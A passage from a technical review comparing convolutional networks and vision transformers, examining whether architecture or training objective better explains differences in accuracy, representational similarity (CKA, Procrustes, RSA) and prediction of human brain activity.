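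ViT gained more than ConvNeXt from a larger model, improving by 6.3 points from base to large while ConvNeXt improved by 4.9. Chen, Yu and colleagues conclude that a purely convolutional network has limited capacity when data is abundant. But ConvNeXt beat the ViT with 32-pixel patches and lost only to ViTs with smaller patches. ConvNeXt's final grid is as coarse as the 32-pixel ViT's, so its disadvantage may come from resolution rather than convolution. Training a ConvNeXt with one fewer downsampling step would test this. Chen, Yu and colleagues measured the models' accuracy but did not measure how similar their layers were.

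None of these comparisons repeats a network with different random seeds. Graemer and Di Caprio (2026), in *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*, trained a different pair, EfficientNet-B5 and ViT-B/16, on microscope images of cells. They started each network from random weights and from pretrained ones, with three seeds per combination.

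| Accuracy (%) | Random start | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B5 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87.8 | 90.5 |

Pretraining raised accuracy by 3.4 points for the CNN and 2.7 for the ViT, while the CNN led the ViT by only 0.2 points without pretraining and 0.9 with it. All the networks used the same optimizer and augmentation, but the randomly initialized ones trained for longer, which should have reduced the benefit of pretraining. Halving the patch width of a smaller ViT from 16 to 8 pixels raised accuracy by 0.9 points, about as much as the CNN's lead with pretraining.

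### Reading finger angles from frozen features

A network can classify objects well without keeping much information about their exact pose. Shkolnikov (2026) used 8,000 photographs of hands to test how much pose information different networks retain. A linear probe received a frozen network's features, averaged over positions, and predicted how far each of the five fingers was bent.

The score is R-squared, the share of the variation in the true angles that the predictions account for:

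R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a true angle, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average true angle. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. If the true angles are 20, 40 and 60 degrees and the predictions are 30, 40 and 50, R² is 1 − 200/800, or 0.75.

| Network | Training | R² |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-L, a ViT | ImageNet-1K labels | 0.379 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1K labels | 0.405 |
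| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-22K, then ImageNet-1K labels | 0.455 |
| Five large ViTs | Self-supervised or image-text | 0.547 to 0.559 |

Changing the architecture makes a difference of 0.026, compared with 0.050 for adding ImageNet-22K. The five ViTs in the last row score about 0.17 higher than DeiT3-L. Shkolnikov concludes that the training objective matters more than the architecture.

The gap between DeiT3-L and the other ViTs is strong evidence that training matters, because all of them are ViTs of roughly the same size. The gap can't be attributed to the objective alone, since the five better networks also learned from different, generally much larger datasets. The table also doesn't show whether architecture matters under the newer objectives, because it includes no self-supervised or image-text ConvNeXt.

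ConvNeXt-L's small lead over DeiT3-L is best treated as a tie. The comparison has only one network of each kind, and they differ in size, with 198 million parameters in ConvNeXt-L and 304 million in DeiT3-L. Shkolnikov regards differences below 0.03 as unimportant in practice. The probe's settings were also chosen on the test images. Repeating the evaluation without that advantage for DINOv2 lowered its R² by 0.029, which is more than the gap between ConvNeXt-L and DeiT3-L. About two fifths of ConvNeXt-L's lead comes from the thumb, whose angle varies so little that no network predicted it well.

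The five best ViTs also had similar scores but different representations. Two of them, CLIP and the image-text model SigLIP 2, differed by only 0.008 in R² but had a CKA of 0.41.

### ConvNeXt and ViT with the same teacher

*DINOv3* partly supplies the missing combination, because its ConvNeXt and ViT students learned from the same large self-supervised ViT. On ADE20K, a segmentation test, ConvNeXt-B scores 26.5 after training on ImageNet-22K labels and 46.3 after learning from the DINOv3 teacher. ViT-B, trained by the same teacher, scores 51.8. Changing the training therefore adds 19.8 points, and switching from ConvNeXt to ViT adds another 5.5.

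On ImageNet-R, the new training adds 19.9 points to ConvNeXt-B at 256 pixels, which puts it half a point ahead of ViT-B. The ViT's lead in segmentation may come partly from its finer grid, since ConvNeXt lowers the resolution by a factor of 32 and the ViT by 16. A ViT teacher might also be easier to distill into a ViT student than into a ConvNeXt.

### A contrary result from head-camera video

Architecture seems to play a larger role in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues, February 2026). The researchers trained networks on 64 million frames from head-mounted cameras, cropping each frame around the place where the wearer was probably looking. The networks learned, without labels, to give similar representations to frames a few seconds apart. The researchers report that ViTs outperformed ResNets "across all spatial and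 temporal configurations".

The ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 were trained on the same data with the same objective, a version of MoCo, but their training recipes differed. The ResNet used the LARS optimizer, almost no weight decay and a learning-rate warmup over the first 1% of training. The ViT used AdamW, a weight decay of 0.1, twice as many images per GPU and a warmup over the first 40%. The ViT also has more than three times as many parameters.

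The recognition results also don't support a claim this broad. The table gives average linear-probe accuracy for networks trained on frames up to three seconds apart.

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object categories | 46.9 | 43.0 | 46.8 |
| Fine-grained categories | 38.4 | 46.1 | 50.4 |
| Individual objects | 67.0 | 64.0 | 69.0 |
| Scenes | 43.0 | 41.3 | 41.5 |

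The ViT has a large lead only on fine-grained categories, such as car models. ResNet-50 matches it on object categories and beats it on scenes at all five crop sizes tested. ConvNeXt-B, which has no attention, closes almost two thirds of the fine-grained gap between ResNet-50 and the ViT, but it does worse than ResNet-50 on the other tasks. ConvNeXt-B is also very sensitive to the training method. Its fine-grained accuracy is only 28.4% when it is trained on whole frames without temporal learning.

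The ViT's advantage is more consistent on another measure. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used CKA to compare each network's object representations with statistics on which objects appear together in photographs. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, the ViT scored 0.09 to 0.16 higher than the ResNet in all four versions of the training. Changing the training changed the ViT's score by at most 0.08 and the ResNet's by 0.02.

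This is an exception to the pattern in the other comparisons, but the changes in training were also much smaller than a switch from class labels to captions. The CKA scores may also be inflated. COCO has only 80 object categories, far fewer than the networks have features, which inflates standard CKA, and the paper doesn't mention a correction. The inflation could differ between a ResNet and a ViT. The ViT also led with two other image collections, so the advantage isn't specific to COCO. Schaumlöffel and colleagues don't report these scores for ConvNeXt-B. Those results would help show whether the advantage comes from attention or from design components that ResNet-50 lacks.

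## Whether large collections of models group by architecture or by training

Studies of matched pairs can isolate a single change, but each covers only a few networks. Other researchers have measured the similarity of every pair of networks in much larger collections to see which ones group together. Their results appear to conflict, because networks group by architecture in one collection and by training objective in another. Much of the disagreement comes from the collections containing different networks, and some comes from the choice of similarity measure.

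### A collection that groups by architecture

Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, conclude that architectural family is the main predictor of how similar two networks are. Their collection contains these networks:

| Family | Networks | Training |
|---|---|---|
| CNNs | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels, CIFAR-10 labels, or none (random weights) |
| Small ViTs | ViT-Tiny/16, DeiT-Tiny/16 | Class labels |
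| Larger ViTs | CLIP ViT-B/32, BLIP ViT-B/16, the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5 | Images with text |
| Larger ViTs | DINOv2-Base | Images alone, without labels |

Sirikova and Chan compared transformers and CNNs on 5,000 enlarged CIFAR-10 images, using CKA and Procrustes similarity. The transformers formed a tight cluster and the CNNs a looser one. They attribute the similarity among the transformers' representations to self-attention.

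The collection provides some evidence that architecture affects representations. Some of its transformers learned from labels, others from text and others from images alone, yet they resembled one another more than they resembled the ResNets. If only the training objective mattered, DeiT, which learned from labels, would be closer to a label-trained ResNet than to DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

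But every trained CNN in the collection learned from class labels, so a comparison between families often changes the objective too. Sirikova and Chan illustrate the divide with ResNet-50 and DINOv2, which are less alike than DeiT-Tiny and ViT-Tiny. ResNet-50 and DINOv2 differ in architecture, objective, training data and size, while DeiT-Tiny and ViT-Tiny are both small label-trained ViTs with the same patch size. Suppose DeiT-Tiny and ViT-Tiny have a similarity of 0.8, and changing the architecture and changing the objective each lower similarity by 0.2. ResNet-50 and DINOv2 would then have a similarity of 0.4, and only half of the difference would come from architecture.

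Even the part of the grouping that does come from architecture may not be due to attention. All the CNNs are ResNets, with batch normalization, stages and global average pooling, and all the transformers are isotropic. The transformers cluster together even though their patch sizes range from 14 to 32 pixels, but the collection has no ConvNeXt or Swin to separate the effect of attention from that of other design components. LLaVA takes its image encoder from CLIP, so those two may resemble each other because of shared training. The CNNs with random weights or CIFAR-10 training probably loosen the CNN cluster for reasons unrelated to convolution.

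Sirikova and Chan also don't describe how they summarized positions and tokens before comparing layers. The experiments with class tokens and average pooling showed that this choice alone can make a ViT look more or less like a ResNet.

### What different measures ignore

CKA and Procrustes similarity disagreed substantially on 4 of 21 pairs that Sirikova and Chan examined. This is possible because each measure ignores different changes to a representation. Let X and Y contain the responses of two layers to the same images, with one column for each neuron. Three common measures transform X to match Y as closely as possible:

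- Linear prediction allows any matrix L and minimizes ‖Y − XL‖².
- Procrustes alignment allows only a rotation or reflection R and minimizes ‖Y − XR‖², so distances between images stay the same.
- Soft matching pairs individual neurons. It minimizes Σ P(k, l) · ‖x(k) − y(l)‖², where x(k) and y(l) are single neurons and the matching weights P(k, l) cannot be negative.

Soft matching gives every neuron within a layer the same total weight. If the two layers have the same number of neurons, the best solution is a one-to-one pairing. Otherwise, a neuron can split its weight among several partners.

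*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) scores each method by correlating every neuron's response with its reconstructed response and averaging over neurons. A hypothetical two-neuron network illustrates how the scores can differ. One neuron responds +1 to dogs and −1 to cars, and the other responds +1 to grass and −1 to sand. All four combinations of object and background are equally common. The table compares this network with three altered copies.

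| Neurons in the copy | Soft matching | Procrustes | Linear prediction | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background; object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Object + background; background − object | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Object; object + background | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.80 |

Swapping the neurons changes none of the scores. A rotation mixes the two properties within each neuron, which lowers only the soft matching score. The last copy also stretches some directions relative to others, so the Procrustes and CKA scores fall as well. Linear prediction gives a perfect score for all three copies because object and background remain readable from each.

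### Thirty-five networks trained on ImageNet-1K

Wu and colleagues compared similarity measures using 35 networks, all trained on the same images, ImageNet-1K. The collection contains 14 supervised CNNs (AlexNet, VGGs and ResNets), four supervised ViTs, four ConvNeXts, four Swins, four self-supervised ResNet-50s and five self-supervised ViTs.

Their main score for the gap between families is called d-prime:

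d′ = (mean within − mean between) / √(½ · (variance within + variance between))

If similarity averages 0.8 within families and 0.5 between them, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1, d′ is 3. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each network is much closer to its own family than to any other. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random pair from the same family is more similar than a random pair from different families. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

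| Measure | d′ | Silhouette | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Linear prediction | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Among the three measures that fit a transformation, separation between the families falls as the transformation becomes more flexible. The follow-up study by Wu and colleagues used the same 35 networks and added linear CKA, which scored 3.91, almost the same as RSA. Two versions of canonical correlation, which ignore nearly all linear changes, scored only 1.55 and 1.02. Much of the difference between the families therefore seems to lie in how strongly and in which directions they represent information that a linear readout could recover from any of them.

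Separating model families well doesn't make a measure more accurate. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this standard by intuition, and that networks from different families may in fact converge. Their second test partly avoids this circularity by using brain scans, where anatomy defines the groups. In scans of four people who viewed the same 1,000 photographs, RSA, CKA and soft matching again did better than linear prediction, this time at separating visual regions.

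### Objective or architecture among the 35 networks

Architecture and training objective both clearly affect how the models in this collection group, and which appears stronger depends on the measure. RSA and soft matching reliably separate supervised CNNs from self-supervised ones, but clustering the networks by RSA alone mainly gives a coarse division between CNNs and transformers.

Wu and colleagues obtained a different grouping by combining all the measures with Similarity Network Fusion. This method turns each measure's scores into a graph linking similar networks, then repeatedly updates each graph using the average of the others. This strengthens links that several measures support and weakens isolated ones. In the combined graph, supervised CNNs and supervised ViTs stayed apart, but self-supervised ResNets were closer to self-supervised ViTs than to supervised ResNets, so for these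 networks the training objective mattered more than the architecture.

The combined graph reached a d′ of 12.42, more than three times the best single score. The method reinforces groups of neighbours by design, so this doesn't mean that the families are three times as distinct. The clusters also changed with the test images. On CIFAR-10, the supervised networks grouped as before, but the self-supervised ones did not.

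ConvNeXt and Swin grouped together, although ConvNeXt uses convolution and Swin uses attention. Both have stages, layer normalization and average pooling, and Liu and colleagues based ConvNeXt's training recipe on those of DeiT and Swin. The supervised CNNs and ViTs that separated differ in nearly all of these respects. One would expect this pattern if design components and training recipe affect similarity more than the choice between convolution and attention does, but the comparison used published weights and so did not control the exact recipes.

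ConvNeXt and Swin also grouped with the ViTs trained as masked autoencoders (MAE). Wu and colleagues suggest that modern architectures and masked training lead to related solutions. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that all self-supervised networks form a single cluster, since MAE is also self-supervised, and at best the boundary between the clusters is not sharp.

How features were extracted could contribute to the division between supervised CNNs and ViTs. Wu and colleagues averaged each ViT's patch tokens and left out the class token. The resulting features are similar in form to a CNN's pooled features, but a CNN predicts directly from its pooled features, whereas Raghu and colleagues found that upper-layer patch tokens in a ViT with a class token predict the class poorly. Repeating the comparison with ViTs trained to predict from averaged patch tokens would show how much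 of the division remains.

### Sixty-four networks and 23 datasets

Ciernik and colleagues make the strongest case that models group by training objective in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. They computed linear CKA between all pairs of 64 networks on 23 sets of images. For three of these sets (ImageNet, flowers and medical images), they drew a map that places networks with similar patterns of similarity close together. Networks trained on images paired with text formed a distinct cluster on all three maps, as did most of the self-supervised networks. The networks did not obviously group by architecture or size.

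These clusters can't be attributed to the objective alone, because the objective varied with both the training data and where in the network the features were taken. Only image-text networks had trained on the largest datasets, all the networks trained on the larger version of ImageNet were supervised, and no image-text network had trained on either version. Ciernik and colleagues point out this overlap between objective and data. They also usually took features from the penultimate layer of supervised networks, the average-pooling layer of self-supervised ones and the image encoder's output for image-text ones. Architecture similarly varied with the objective in Sirikova and Chan's collection.

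Two networks might be very similar on photographs of flowers but not on medical images, so Ciernik and colleagues tested whether the network pairs that are more similar than others on one dataset are also more similar on another. For each pair of datasets, they correlated the CKA scores of all the network pairs on the two datasets. The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Self-supervised networks had the most consistent similarities across datasets, and the similarities between supervised and image-text networks were the least consistent.

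CNNs and transformers did not differ significantly in consistency, though similarities between the two families were slightly less consistent than similarities within each family. Consistency measures whether the more similar pairs of models remain so across datasets, so it could be high even if CNNs and ViTs were always dissimilar. This result is therefore not direct evidence that architecture has little effect on what a network represents. The maps are more direct evidence on that question, but they were judged by eye.

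The dependence on test images weakens Sirikova and Chan's case. They justify using CIFAR-10 partly by saying that measures such as CKA are relatively insensitive to the choice of images, but Ciernik and colleagues found notable inconsistencies between ImageNet and other datasets, particularly CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The division that Sirikova and Chan found on enlarged CIFAR-10 images might be weaker or stronger on the photographs most of these networks were trained to recognize.

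High accuracy doesn't guarantee similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate networks had low CKA. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, accurate networks tended to have more similar representations. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs offer more clues from context, so several strategies can work.

None of these collections meets all the conditions needed to settle the dispute. A collection would have to include CNNs and ViTs trained on the same images, some with labels, some with text and some with images alone, and use the same readout for every network.

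### Predicting brain activity

Researchers can compare networks by how well their features predict human brain activity, which doesn't require choosing one network as the standard. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood flow in small volumes of the brain, called voxels, while a person looks at pictures. Researchers fit a regression from a network's features to each voxel's responses, then test the predictions on new pictures. A high correlation between predicted and measured responses means the network's features contain information related to that voxel's activity.

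In *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models*, Conwell et al. (2021) tested 72 networks on 16 regions of the visual system. Networks without convolution, such as transformers and MLP-Mixers, predicted brain activity about as well as convolutional networks. The training task had clear effects, and networks trained to categorize images or to learn without labels did relatively well.

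*Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled comparison by Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024). In that study, CNNs and ViTs trained under matched conditions predicted responses in the human ventral visual stream, the pathway used to recognize objects, about equally well, and the choice of training images mattered more than architecture. This agrees with the results from matched pairs of ConvNeXts and ViTs, where training usually affected behaviour more than architecture did.

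The 2024 comparison scored each network by the layer that best predicted each brain region, so two networks could tie even if that layer was early in one and late in the other. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) found that different objectives and training data led to very different arrangements of intermediate layers in networks with the same architecture, even when their brain-prediction scores were similar. In CLIP, successive layers matched successive stages of the visual system, while networks trained for classification or segmentation had less orderly arrangements.

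### Layers and timing in EEG

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity at the scalp. It locates activity less precisely than fMRI but tracks it from moment to moment. Baghel and colleagues used recordings from ten people. They fitted the predictions on 16,540 images and tested them on 200, comparing predicted and measured responses at 17 electrodes in steps of 10 milliseconds.

The collection had six CNNs and two ViTs. Two pairs among them help separate the effects of architecture and training objective. MoCo-v1 is a ResNet-50 trained without labels, so it differs from an ordinary ResNet-50 in its training objective. CLIP's ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 share an objective but differ in architecture. The table gives peak correlations for features from all layers combined.

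| Network | Training | ViT tokens used | Peak correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | | 0.670 |
| MoCo-v1, ResNet-50 | No labels | | 0.673 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Images with text | | 0.659 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Images with text | All | 0.640 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Images with text | Class token only | 0.476 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | No labels | All | 0.656 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | No labels | Class token only | 0.477 |

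The readout has the largest effect. Keeping every token instead of only the class token raises the CLIP ViT's score by 0.164, while changing the architecture shifts the score by 0.019 and removing labels from ResNet-50's training shifts it by 0.003. Averaging the patch tokens lowers the score almost as much as discarding them. Comparing a CNN's full feature maps with only a ViT's class token would therefore show a large gap, mostly because the ViT's spatial information had been discarded.

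The peaks all came between 111 and 118 milliseconds after the image appeared. The families differed more in later activity and deeper layers. The CNNs' early layers predicted EEG best, and prediction worsened with depth. The ViTs' later blocks still predicted activity after 200 milliseconds, and with all tokens kept, the correspondence lasted until about 400 to 500 milliseconds at some electrodes.

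Baghel and colleagues attribute the CNNs' decline partly to a "classification bottleneck", in which training on a fixed set of categories discards other information. Their own controls are evidence against this explanation, because correspondence also fades in the deep layers of MoCo-v1 and CLIP's ResNet-50, neither of which was trained to predict ImageNet classes.

Loss of positional information is a more promising explanation. The final CNN layers in the comparison include fully connected layers and CLIP's pooling layer, which no longer keep a separate vector for each position. The final ViT blocks still keep these vectors, and Baghel and colleagues showed how much ViTs lose without them. Pooling may not be the whole explanation, because CORnet-S, a CNN modelled on stages of the visual cortex, already fades at the stage before its classifier. A fairer test would compare the last spatial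 feature map of CLIP's ResNet-50 with all the tokens in the last block of its ViT. It is also unclear how large the ViTs' late advantage is within the CLIP pair, because Baghel and colleagues show the differences between deep layers in curves and heatmaps, without a summary score.

### Why equal prediction allows different representations

Two networks can predict a voxel equally well if they share the features relevant to it, because regression can give any feature more or less weight. Suppose one network has a neuron for the object with a standard deviation of 1 and a neuron for the background with a standard deviation of 3. A second network has the same object neuron, but its other neuron responds to color, also with a standard deviation of 3. If object, background and color vary independently, linear CKA between the networks is 1/82, or about 0.01. But both networks perfectly predict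 a voxel that responds only to the object, because the regression gives the other neuron zero weight.

The reverse can happen too, because CKA can miss weakly represented features. If only one of two networks represents the background, only that network can predict a voxel that responds to it, even when the CKA between the networks is close to 1. A feature's importance can't be reliably judged by how strongly a network represents it. *Representation Biases* reports that networks represent some features more strongly than others because of the features' complexity or how common they are in the data. Transformers and CNNs both have such biases, which generally persist under different optimizers and regularization.

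Conwell et al. found that reweighting substantially improved brain prediction and that the fitted weights generalized to thousands of new images. Reweighting is therefore useful for finding out what information a network contains, but it can conceal differences in how strongly networks represent it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the negligible effect of architecture on brain prediction may partly reflect insensitive measures. Their results support this concern, since linear prediction was the weakest of their first four measures at telling network families apart.

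Some evidence also suggests that brains and networks overlap mainly in the dimensions that many networks share. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions most similar to human brain activity were those that recurred across networks. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. If that is right, a brain-prediction score depends largely on what CNNs and ViTs have in common, and their remaining dimensions could differ a great deal with little effect on the score.

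*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) examines a network's pattern of alignment across several brain regions instead of its score on one region at a time. Networks that seemed equivalent on a single region diverged sharply on this test. Applying it to CLIP's ResNet-50 and ViT, with positions kept in both, would show whether they differ because of architecture despite their nearly equal EEG scores.
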